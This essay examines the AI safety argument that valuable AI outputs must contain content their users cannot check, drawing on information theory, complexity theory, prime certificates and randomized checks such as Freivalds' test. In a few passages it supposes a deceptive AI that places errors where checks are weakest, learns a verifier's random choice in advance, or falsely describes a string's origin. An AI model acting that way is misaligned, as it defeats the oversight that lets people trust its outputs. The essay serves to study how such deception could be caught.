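# Whether valuable AI outputs must contain content their users cannot check

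## The argument and the terms it depends on

An output is whatever an AI gives its user in reply to a request, such as an answer, proof, program, document, design or plan. Generation means producing an output that has some wanted property, and checking means deciding whether a given output has it. Writers also call checking "verification" or "evaluation". If a user asks an AI for a program that sorts lists, the AI does the generation, and the user can check the program by running it on a few lists to see whether they come out in order.

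According to one argument in AI safety, a valuable AI output must contain something its user cannot check. Trusting a system means relying on what it produces without confirming it, and checking is the obvious alternative. If people cannot check the outputs they most want, they can use a very capable AI only by trusting it.

### The argument in steps

1. An output helps its user only if it supplies something the user lacked.
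2. What the user lacked, the user cannot compare with their own knowledge.
3. So the user cannot check the part of the output that helps, and that part goes unchecked.
4. The more an AI helps, the larger that part is. An AI able to help greatly therefore has to be trusted.

The premise about help is close to a truism, though it covers more than knowledge. A user who has an AI write a routine letter to save ten minutes lacks the letter, but not the knowledge to write it. The argument is about bigger things, such as plans that people could not have made. A 2022 text on the website of MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes a case where the AI knows "that some action sequence results in the world we want" and people do not.

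If the argument is sound, reviewing an AI's outputs protects people only where the AI adds little. Before giving a system any large task, its developers would need grounds for trust that do not come from inspecting its answers, such as how they trained it or what they can find out about its aims. If the argument is unsound, people can use a system nobody trusts by keeping only the outputs that pass a check. In *Automation and Validation*, the consultant Cook (2025) remarks that an AI whose work is correct 90% of the time could be very valuable to anyone able to identify the other 10%. Cook is describing accidental errors. A system trying to mislead its user would put its errors where the check was weakest, so the same error rate could do far more harm.

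### Two senses of "lacked"

The inference from lacking something to being unable to check it already appears in Plato's *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for what they do not know. Even if you came across it, he asks, "how will you know that this is the thing you did not know?" Haslanger's *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry* sets out the argument for students.

One reply is that a searcher can have a test for the answer without having the answer. The computer scientists Newell and Simon (1976) described problem solving as generating possible solutions, one after another, until one satisfies a "problem defining test", which the solver has from the start. Most people have forgotten a name and then recognised it as soon as somebody else said it.

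So "lacked" can mean that content is new to the user or that the user cannot check it. Content is new if the user could not have stated it before receiving the output, and uncheckable if the user cannot confirm it afterwards without more effort than the check is worth. The argument starts from a premise about new content and reaches a conclusion about uncheckable content.

An example from arithmetic shows the difference between them. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the mathematician Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest, around 1960, that gave him five minutes and no calculator to factor 8051 (write it as a product of smaller whole numbers). He knew that trial division was sure to work if he tried each possible divisor up to the square root of 8051, which is just under 90. But he suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem.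 The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², and so (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

Now suppose somebody tells a user in Pomerance's position that the answer is 83 × 97. The user did not know this, and finding it by trial division would have taken 23 divisions even using only primes, since 83 is the 23rd prime. Confirming it takes one multiplication: 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3, which is 249, leaves 8051. The check works regardless of who supplied the factors, how they found them or whether they are honest. Pomerance makes the same point about factoring methods in general. Anyone can easily test whether a proposed factor *d* divides *n*, so mathematicians get by quite well with methods that nobody has proved to work.

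In computer science terms, the prover supplies an output and any evidence for it, and the verifier checks the output with fewer resources than the prover had. Here the evidence is just the pair of factors.

All of the useful content in "83 × 97" was new to the user, and the user could check all of it. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the outputs people most want from a powerful AI are unlike a factorization. There is some reason to take this premise seriously, because a small change in the question can remove the quick check. Suppose the number had been 8053 and the answer had been that it has no factors apart from 1 and itself. This is a universal claim, a claim that nothing of some kind exists, and no single example proves it, whereas one example does prove the existential claim that 8051 has a factor between 1 and itself. To confirm the answer about 8053 by trial division,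 the user has to test all 24 primes below 90, which is as much work as the prover did. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, explains that absence is typically harder to establish because the person checking has to know that the search was thorough enough. Cook adds that some problems do allow quickly checked evidence that no solution exists.

How much an output tells its user is separate from how hard it is to confirm, and is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when the user thought both answers equally likely, and *k* bits pick out one possibility from 2ᵏ equally likely ones. Suppose a user knows that the smaller factor of 8051 is one of the 24 primes below 90 and thinks each equally likely. Being told "83" gives this user log₂ 24 bits, or about 4.6, whether or not the user can check the answer by multiplying.

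### What finding and checking cost

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to follow step by step. Its running time is the number of steps it takes, and theorists study how that number grows with the size of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the size of a problem about numbers should be measured by the number of digits rather than by the number itself, because a short string of digits can represent a very large number.

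Running time grows polynomially if it stays below some fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. It grows exponentially if each extra digit multiplies it by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ. The school method of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. Trial division, which factors a number by trying every divisor up to its square root, takes exponential time. Suppose a clerk performs one step a second, and count each attempted division as one step, although it would really take more. If two numbers of 30 binary digits have a 60-digit product, multiplying them takes about 900 steps, or 15 minutes. Finding them from the product by trial division can take 2³⁰ steps, or about 34 years. For a 120-digit product of two 60-digit numbers, the multiplication takes an hour and the search can take more than 36 billion years.

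The fastest factoring method known in 2011 took roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of *n* steps, according to Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). That grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ but still faster than any polynomial. Theorists generally call polynomial algorithms efficient and exponential ones inefficient. Aaronson concedes that this is a rule of thumb, since an algorithm that took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice, while one that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps might be fine. By the same rule, a check is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions have such a check.

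Finding an answer can be far harder than checking it. In Cook's example, someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and asks for them back. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow, though, and as of December 2026 there is particular reason not to assume it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, which US agencies judged to be no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that, as of December 3, no AI company had publicly announced a way to crack RSA, a widely used encryption scheme that relies on factoring being hard. A fast factoring algorithm would break RSA, but the example of 8051 would still hold, because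 factors would become easy to find and remain easy to check by multiplying them.

### Unchecked and uncheckable

Content is unchecked when the user has not confirmed it, whether or not they could have. It is easy in this argument to confuse unchecked content with uncheckable content, but people could check much of what they leave unchecked. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trial of CoSLR, an AI system that helps people carry out systematic literature reviews, which gather and summarise the existing studies on a question. After a short session, 63 participants rated their trust in its output on a five-point scale. Twenty-two chose 4 or 5, indicating that they would accept its summaries and reports without further human checking. Nineteen chose 1 or 2, meaning that they would verify them, and 22 were neutral. A reader can compare a summary of a published study with the study itself,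 so the 22 trusting participants were willing to skip a check they could have made. These are stated intentions, since nobody in the trial completed a full review, and the trial does not establish how many people would have skipped the check in practice.

More time, better tools or more diligent users can help when content is unchecked but somebody could check it. They don't help with uncheckable content, unless a new tool makes the check easy enough to be worth doing. So whether an output is uncheckable depends partly on who is checking, what tools they have and how much is at stake.

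### Four meanings of "cannot check"

The phrase "cannot check" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the user cannot check the output before acting on it, cannot check it with less effort than doing the work would take, cannot check it with certainty, or cannot check every property that matters. An output can be checkable in one of these senses but not in another.

"Cannot check" could mean "cannot check in advance", since some outputs show their quality only in use. The MIRI essay gives the example of showing people in the thirteenth century the correct design for an air conditioner. They could not tell from the design why the air would come out cold, because it relies on laws of physics they did not know, but they could build it and feel the air. That is a good way to check an air conditioner, because a failed one does little harm, but a bad way to check a plan whose failure nobody could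 undo. On this reading, the argument depends on how much harm a trial can do and whether people can first try the output on a small scale.

In one sense, users cannot check an output if checking it takes at least as much work as producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei compares tasks by how hard they are to check relative to how hard they are to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as working it out. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a one-line proposal for a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") would take years of study to confirm. When checking is as hard as doing the task, a user who insists on checking gains nothing by asking the AI, and a user who could not have done the task cannot check the output at all. Wei also points out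 that preparation can make checking easier. For example, a programmer with good test cases can quickly check a solution that would be tedious to check by reading.

"Cannot check" may mean *cannot check with certainty*. A check is sound if it rejects false claims, either always or with a stated high probability. Multiplying in full is a sound check of the claim that 83 × 97 = 8051. Comparing only the last digits is not, because it would also accept the false claim that 73 × 97 = 8051, when the product is 7081. Even a sound check can be carried out incorrectly. Cook acknowledges that proof assistants, programs such as Lean and Rocq that check each step of a formally written mathematical proof, might contain bugs. But a false result would get through only if the AI's proof contained an error that exploited an unknown bug. If "check" means "make certain", people can check almost nothing, including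 their own arithmetic, so it is more useful to ask how much doubt a given check leaves.

A check on an output may not cover every property that matters to the user. Multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051, but a user who wanted prime factors must also make sure that neither number splits further, by dividing each of them by 2, 3, 5 and 7. That is easy because the user can say exactly what "prime" requires. An exact statement of the property an output is supposed to have is a specification. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon says that a well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Many requests come with no such criterion, and a user may be able to check only part of what they want. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Cunningham treats it as easy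 to verify that code passes a specific test and hard to verify that it fulfils a specification.

A proof assistant shifts the difficulty from checking the proof to checking the specification. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof that runs to hundreds of pages. If the proof is written in Lean, the software checks it, and a person only has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant by the theorem. This is much less work, but according to the essay, a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. Cook encountered a similar problem while doing work for Amazon's drone program, when he looked into collision-avoidance software that had a formal proof of correctness. The proof covered two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, but aircraft that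 flew this way would not have needed the software.

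## What it means for an output to be informative: Shannon's measure and its successors, from 1948

The first premise of the argument is that an output helps only if it supplies something the user lacked. Theories of information offer ways to measure how much a message supplies. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) addresses a problem in telegraph and telephone engineering, which is how to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. In Shannon's theory, a message to which the receiver gave probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a message conveys more the less likely the receiver thought it was.

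Suppose an engineer has a broken machine and thinks the fault is in the pump with probability 1/2, the valve with probability 1/4, and the sensor or the cable with probability 1/8 each. An AI that names the pump supplies 1 bit, and one that names the cable supplies 3 bits. The average over the four possible messages is 1.75 bits, which Shannon called the entropy. If the engineer had already been certain it was the pump, that answer would supply −log₂ 1, or 0 bits. On this measure, an output that repeats what its user was already sure of supplies no information, as the premise requires.

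The measure does not depend on whether the message is true. If the AI names the cable and the fault is in the pump, the message still carries 3 bits. The philosophers Bar-Hillel and Carnap, who applied the measure to sentences in 1953, accepted this. A self-contradictory sentence has probability 0 and therefore the highest score. In *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2008), D'Agostino and Floridi quote them as saying that such a sentence "is too informative to be true".

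### What a message is worth

Decision theorists measure a source of messages by how much better the receiver can expect to do with it than without it. Decision analysts, following Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s, call this difference the value of information. It is zero if no message from the source would change what the receiver does.

The standard example in *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) has two possible states of the world and two actions, and the decision maker scores only by choosing the action that matches the state. Suppose exactly one of a machine's two pumps is faulty, and the engineer has time to replace only one. Replacing the faulty pump is worth 100 points and replacing the other is worth nothing. If the engineer thinks each pump is equally likely to be faulty, either choice has an expected score of 50.

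Now an AI says "pump B". If the AI is always right, the engineer replaces B and scores 100, so the AI is worth 50 points. If it is right only 60% of the time, the engineer should still follow it but can expect only 60, so it is worth 10. In both cases the engineer expected to hear "pump B" with probability 1/2, so the words are equally surprising and carry 1 bit. Shannon's theory has a separate quantity, mutual information, for how much the words reveal about the pumps. It is the average reduction in the receiver's uncertainty about the thing in question, and it is 1 bit for the AI that is always right and about 0.03 bits for the one that is right 60% of the time.

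A doubtful message can be surprising and still be useless. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the fault is in pump A and otherwise suspects pump B, and an AI that is right 80% of the time says "pump B". The chance of hearing this was only 26%, made up of an 8% chance that B is faulty and the AI is right, and an 18% chance that A is faulty and the AI is wrong. The message therefore carries almost 2 bits. But the chance that B is faulty is now only about 31% (8/26), so the engineer should still replace A. The message could change that decision only if the AI were right more than 90% of the time.

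Suppose next that the engineer can open pump B and look, which takes 5 points off the score. Always looking, without asking the AI, gives a score of 95. If the engineer instead opens the pump only when the AI's answer is "pump B", and otherwise replaces A without looking, the expected score is 96.7. The AI, which previously added nothing, now adds 1.7 points because it helps the engineer decide when to look. Whether the engineer can open the pump depends on the pump, not on how surprising the message was or how often the AI is right.

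In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one source is better than another for every user, whatever their goals. Under a definition Blackwell took from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, α is more informative than β if someone using α can do at least as well in every decision problem as someone using β. For problems with two possible states, Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when β is a garbled version of α, meaning someone could produce β's messages by adding noise to α's. The 60% AI is a garbled version of the perfect one, since anyone could imitate it by reversing the perfect AI's answer 40% of the time. Similarly, an AI's message alone is a garbled version of the message together with the result of a check. A check that uses no resources therefore never leaves a rational user worse off, and one that uses some is worth making when the expected gain outweighs the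 resources used.

### The scandal of deduction

Both accounts give the wrong result for the factors of 8051. Those factors follow from the number, and 83 × 97 could not equal anything else. A reasoner who had worked out every consequence of what they knew would already give the answer probability 1, so being told it would supply 0 bits. Blackwell's decision maker is such a reasoner and would pay nothing for it.

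The same is true of every proof. A conclusion follows from its premises exactly when "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true" holds in all possible circumstances, and such a statement carries no information. If this were the only way to measure information, an AI that factored a 2,000-digit number would have given its user no information.

Measuring information by the length of computer programs, as the mathematician Kolmogorov did, does not help either. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* contrasts Shannon's approach, which deals with messages from a random source, with Kolmogorov's, which assigns each individual object the length of the shortest program that generates it. A short trial-division program factors any number if it runs for long enough. Once the user has the number, its factors therefore add at most the length of that program, however large the number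 is.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka named this problem the "scandal of deduction" in 1973. In a passage that D'Agostino and Floridi quote, he imagines a clever freshman who has just heard that logical truths have no factual content and asks, "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?"

The philosopher Hempel wrote in 1945 that a theorem says nothing objectively new beyond its axioms, although it may be new to us because we had not noticed that they implied it. Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection that one proposition follows from another. For propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table is such a notation, with a row for every combination of true and false. But a table for *n* basic statements has 2ⁿ rows. With 60 statements, a computer inspecting a billion rows a second would need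 more than 36 years. D'Agostino and Floridi observe that there is probably no feasible method for testing whether a conclusion follows in every case, even in propositional logic. They find it odd to say that a conclusion's information is "contained" in the premises if nobody can feasibly get it out.

Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Hintikka explains in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* that a proposition does not always show directly which possibilities it excludes, and that some possibilities that seem open prove to be merely apparent after some inference. Surface information takes account of these apparent possibilities, while depth information ignores them. Deduction can therefore increase surface information but does not change depth information.

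The idea fits 8051 well. Before any division, 24 numbers seem possible to a user as the smaller factor, but 23 of them are not. Hearing "83" rules those out, which gives the user 4.6 bits. Hintikka's formal theory is narrower, however. Under it, a deduction yields new information only if the reasoning brings in new individuals, as when a geometer adds a line to a figure to prove something about it, and deductions in propositional logic yield none. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) also find conceptual and technical difficulties in the theory.

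D'Agostino and Floridi start from propositional logic instead. Suppose a detective knows that a thief left by the door or the window, that leaving by the door would have woken the dog, and that leaving by the window would have woken it too. To conclude that the dog woke, the detective must suppose first that the thief used the door and then that the thief did not, and see that the dog wakes either way. The premises contain neither supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary suppositions virtual information and grade deductions by how deeply the suppositions must be nested. Deductions that need no suppositions are uninformative in a strict sense, and a computer can recognise them quickly. Each further level takes more computation, and the levels together approach the whole of propositional logic. D'Agostino and Larese extend the approach to first-order logic, which also has "all"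 and "some".

The problem of factoring 8051 can take this form too, with one statement for each binary digit of the two unknown factors. Finding the factors from 8051 alone requires virtual information, because the reasoner has to suppose values for some digits, work out the consequences and go back when those conflict. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can confirm them without any virtual information, since multiplication proceeds step by step from known digits.

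*Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) treats the perfect reasoner of the older theories as a limit that real reasoners approach when their computing resources grow. On that view, how informative an output is depends on how much computing its user can do.

### Measures for users with limited computing power

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring a message's value by the work it saves its receiver. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes his comparison between a sequence of coin tosses, which has a lot of information but little value, and an ephemeris, a table of the daily positions of the moon and planets over a hundred years. The ephemeris has no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from redoing the calculations. For Bennett, a message's value lies in what its receiver "could in principle have figured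 out without being told", though only with considerable effort.

Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, formally defines the idea as logical depth. If monkeys typed random programs into a computer, some of the programs would print a particular string of digits. If fewer than one in a thousand of those programs finish within a million steps, the string is a million steps deep, with about 10 bits of confidence. A deep string is therefore evidence of a long computation. Random strings are shallow, because a program that contains the string and prints it out is fast and about as likely as any other that prints it. A long row of zeros is also shallow. The second million digits of π may be deep, but Bennett notes that this is unproven.

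For a factorization, what matters is the depth of the factors given the number. The factors of 8051 have little depth, since a program that just prints "83" is shorter than one that calculates it. For the product of two 1000-digit primes, a program that prints one of the primes needs more than 3,300 bits, whereas a program that finds it by trial division is much shorter but takes an extremely long time to run. Bits chosen at random are far more likely to form the short program, so the factors are deep unless some other short program finds them quickly.

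*Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions about how a computer carries out the steps, the logical depth of a proof's conclusion given its premises grows in proportion to the number of layers of inference between them. A theorem at the end of a long chain of reasoning therefore has high logical depth, even though by Shannon's measure it carries no information for a perfect reasoner who knows the premises.

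The work an output saves differs from the work needed to check it. Someone with an ephemeris can compare tonight's entry with the sky, but that is weak evidence about the other 36,500 or so entries.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change Shannon's theory at a different point. They specify a set 𝒱 of prediction methods that the user is able to apply. The user's uncertainty about *Y*, written H_𝒱(*Y*), is the lowest average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true value that any method in 𝒱 can achieve. The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is the amount by which seeing *X* lowers this:

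I_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = H_𝒱(*Y*) − H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

If 𝒱 contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller 𝒱, computation can create usable information, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. For example, an encrypted message and its decrypted text have the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. But to a user who can't break the code, the encrypted version provides almost no usable information, while the decrypted version may provide a lot. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had used a similar idea in the 1980s to define the knowledge a message conveys.

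Usable information also depends on direction. Xu and colleagues point out that if a function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, its input provides far more usable information about its output than its output does about its input. Multiplying large primes is the standard candidate for such a function. There are more than 2³³⁰⁰ primes with 1000 digits, and if factoring is hard, a user who has the product of two of them can do little better than guess which two, so being told one of them supplies about 3,300 bits of usable information. Once the user has both, multiplying them predicts the product exactly, which makes the answer easy to check.

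Unlike Shannon's measure of surprise, this framework can also show when an output has misled somebody. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which is negative if the input makes a prediction worse than it would have been without it. Suppose a user gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, reads a plausible but wrong AI report, and lowers that to 1/8. The surprise of the right answer rises from 1 bit to 3, so the report provided −2 bits. Calculating this score requires knowing the right answer, so the user cannot use it instead of checking the report.

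Epiplexity, the most recent of these measures, measures what a user with limited computing power can learn from an output and excludes what looks random to them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, motivate it partly with AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning method are both simple to describe, so the classical theories imply that AlphaZero acquired almost no information, which Finzi and colleagues consider plainly wrong.

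Epiplexity is the length of the program that best compresses the data, among all programs that run within a time limit *T*. The best program is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the program itself and the bits still needed to specify the data once the program has made its predictions. The average number of those remaining bits is the time-bounded entropy.

A large collection of products paired with their prime factors has high entropy but little epiplexity (learnable structure) if factoring is hard, because each factor is hard to predict and no pattern helps with the next one. A library of proofs could have much more epiplexity, since techniques and lemmas recur from one proof to another. But epiplexity does not measure correctness, since a library of fallacious proofs that all relied on the same few tricks would also have structure to learn.

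In different ways, these theories support the first premise. A user gains nothing from an output that they could already have predicted, that could not affect what they do, or that saves them no work. None of the theories includes the cost of confirming an output after it arrives, so none supports the step from "new" to "uncheckable". (An argument from 2022 does count "unchecked bits", but those measure how much a check leaves undecided, not how much the user has learned.)

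Shannon entropy and time-bounded entropy can differ greatly, as a case from Finzi and colleagues shows. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but cryptographers assume that they do. Suppose an AI gives its user a million binary digits produced from a 256-bit seed. The string's Shannon entropy is 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits for a user without the seed. If the AI names the generator and supplies the seed, the user can run the generator and compare every digit. If the AI falsely says that the string came from coin tosses, no efficient test of the string would reveal the error.

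## Certificates: answers that are hard to find and cheap to check, from 1971

The 256-bit seed in that case is a certificate, which is extra data that lets a verifier confirm a claim quickly. In the early 1970s, complexity theorists began to study which claims have certificates. Their results are the main technical reason to doubt that new content must be uncheckable.

### Satisfiability and NP

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The computer scientist Stephen Cook (not the consultant John Cook of the earlier sections) gives this example in *The P versus NP Problem* (2022):

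(P or Q or R) and (not-P or Q or not-R) and (P or not-Q or S) and (not-P or not-R or not-S)

Setting P and Q to true and R and S to false makes the formula true. To check this, a reader finds something true in each bracket: P in the first and third, Q in the second, and not-R in the fourth. Finding an assignment by trying them all can take 2ⁿ attempts for *n* variables, one for each row of a truth table, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula.

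Satisfiability is therefore in NP. In the exact definition, a yes-or-no problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time check *R* and a fixed power *k* such that, for every input *w*:

the answer is yes ⇔ some string *y*, of length at most |*w*|ᵏ, passes *R*(*w*, *y*)

Here |*w*| is the length of *w*, and *y* is the certificate. In satisfiability, *w* is the formula and *y* is the assignment. The double arrow means that every true claim has a certificate and no false claim has one, so the check is sound no matter who supplies *y*. The certificate's length is limited because one too long to read would be useless.

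Lance Fortnow gives a more familiar example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose your boss at Meta wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. No known way of finding one is much faster than trying every group of 300. But you can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs.

In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook showed that satisfiability is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof turns the run of a checking machine into a formula. Some variables stand for the symbol in each square of the machine's tape at each step, and others for the machine's position and internal state. The clauses require the run to start from the given input, follow the machine's rules and end in acceptance. The proof leaves the variables for the unknown certificate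 unset, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate would pass. A fast method for satisfiability could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

Theorists call a problem in NP with this property NP-complete. Richard Karp added 20 more in 1972, and people have since found many hundreds, including problems in scheduling and routing. Leonid Levin, working independently in the Soviet Union, published six "universal search problems" in 1973, including satisfiability. Levin's version required finding the certificate, not just learning whether one exists, but for NP-complete problems finding it is not much harder. Someone with a fast yes-or-no method for satisfiability can set P to true and check whether the formula is still satisfiable. If it isn't, they set P to false. They then do the same for Q and each remaining variable, so they find the whole assignment with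 one check per variable.

### What P ≠ NP would establish

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier who can solve the problem quickly needs no certificate. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P. As of December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted it. Most complexity theorists believe it, and Aaronson put his confidence at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

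The conjecture that P ≠ NP concerns the worst case, so it is weaker than the common gloss "checking is easier than finding". In this theory, an algorithm's running time is the longest it takes on any input of a given length, so P ≠ NP would mean only that every fast method fails on some inputs. Stephen Cook points out that every problem in NP might still have a fast algorithm that works on most inputs. Fortnow adds that if P ≠ NP, software could still work fine on the problems people care about, and that if P = NP, the algorithm could still be too slow for anyone to use.

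A result from October 2026 changed the theory considerably but changed nothing for users. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, held that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, even for formulas with three alternatives per bracket, like the one above. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. An internal Claude model had found the algorithm with no human input. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version remains an exhaustive search until the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

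The conjecture also compares finding with checking only for problems in NP, whose solutions can by definition be checked quickly. So P ≠ NP gives no reason to think that a business plan or a drug design is easy to check. Stephen Cook makes nearly this point when he imagines having a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem. A computer could then find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. It might also design aeroplane wings or compose music, but only to the extent that somebody could supply "an efficient algorithm for recognizing a good result".

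The reply to the argument doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, just as the example of 8051 doesn't depend on factoring being hard. If P = NP and the algorithm were practical, users could find certificates themselves, so they would have less need of a powerful AI for this kind of output.

### A certificate that a number is prime

In satisfiability, the certificate is the satisfying assignment itself. The claim that 8053 is prime is harder to support because it covers every possible divisor, and checking it by trial division takes as much work as the prover did. But in 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate.

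Take 31. The prover supplies the number 3, called the base, and the factorization 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. The verifier divides 30 by each of its prime factors, which gives 15, 10 and 6, and then works out what remainders certain powers of 3 leave on division by 31:

| Power | Remainder | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3³⁰ | 1 | must be 1 |
| 3¹⁵ | 30 | must not be 1 |
| 3¹⁰ | 25 | must not be 1 |
| 3⁶ | 16 | must not be 1 |

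Repeated squaring avoids the need to write out 3³⁰. It gives remainders of 9 for 3², 19 for 3⁴ and 20 for 3⁸, and the other remainders can be calculated from these. For example, 3¹⁰ is 3⁸ × 3², and 20 × 9 is 180, which leaves a remainder of 25.

On division by 31, the powers of 3 leave remainders that repeat in a cycle containing 1. Since 3³⁰ leaves 1, the length of the cycle divides 30. Every divisor of 30 below 30 also divides 15, 10 or 6, so a shorter cycle would have put a 1 in at least one of the last three rows. The cycle therefore has length 30, and the powers of 3 leave every remainder from 1 to 30. It follows that any number from 1 to 30 can be multiplied by some number to leave 1. But if 31 had a divisor *d* other than 1 and itself, every multiple of *d* would leave a remainder divisible by *d*, which cannot be 1. So 31 is prime.

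The same method works for 8053, using base 2 and the factorization 8052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵² by 8053 leaves a remainder of 1, while dividing the powers of 2 with exponents 4026, 2684, 732 and 132 leaves 8052, 3497, 2180 and 6694. Trial division is quicker for a number this small, but for a 1000-digit prime it could mean trying about 10⁵⁰⁰ divisors, while each power takes a few thousand squarings and multiplications.

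The verifier must also know that the factors in the certificate are prime. Large factors need their own certificates, as do the factors in those certificates. The collection stays small because each odd prime *q* in it adds only the odd prime factors of (*q* − 1)/2. The numbers therefore shrink fast enough that a prime *p* needs fewer than log₂ *p* certificates in all, or at most 3,321 for a 1000-digit prime.

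Finding the certificate can be much harder than checking it, because the prover has to factor *p* − 1. In 2002 the computer scientists Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primality that needs no certificate. A user can therefore confirm a claim like "8053 is prime" without the prover's help, even though claims of that form seem hard to confirm.

### Checking a matrix product at random

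A verifier can sometimes check an answer without a certificate by making random choices. Suppose an AI is given two 1000 × 1000 matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and returns a matrix C that it claims is their product. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, 1,000 for each of the million entries. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to test the claim without recomputing the product.

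The verifier picks a random column *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by *r*. If C is the product, the two final columns match. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so a round takes about 3 million.

A small example shows how the test catches errors. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims a product C with 51 in place of 50. If the verifier picks *r* = (0, 1), then B times *r* is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). C times *r* is (22, 51), which exposes the error. Picking (1, 1) would also expose it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) would not.

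For matrices of any size, at least half of the possible columns *r* reveal a false product. Suppose the entry in row *i* and column *j* is wrong, and fix every number in *r* except the *j*th. Switching that number from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in row *i* by exactly the size of the error, so the discrepancy can't be zero for both values. A wrong answer passes one round with a chance of at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with a chance of at most 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, which is 6% of the number the schoolbook method needs.

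This chance comes from the verifier's own coin tosses, so it doesn't matter how often the AI makes mistakes or whether it is trying to mislead. The verifier must choose *r* after receiving C, because an AI that knew *r* in advance could construct a false C that passed.

Some algorithms multiply matrices faster than the schoolbook method, and many theorists expected the gap between computing and checking a product nearly to vanish for large matrices. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the old conjecture that a computer could multiply matrices almost as fast as it could write down their entries. OpenAI disproved it on 24 November 2026. For large *n*, the best possible method for *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*²·²⁵ arithmetic steps, while a round of Freivalds' test takes about *n*². The gap is therefore proven for matrix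 multiplication, though it is still a conjecture for satisfiability.

### Software that supplies evidence with its answers

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed that programs come with checkers. A program checker takes the program, an input and the program's answer. It almost certainly accepts if the program is correct on every input, and almost certainly rejects if the answer to this input is wrong. It may run the program on other inputs to see whether the answers are consistent. It must be faster than any known way of solving the problem, so it can't be a second copy of the program with the same bug. Freivalds' test is a checker for matrix multiplication.

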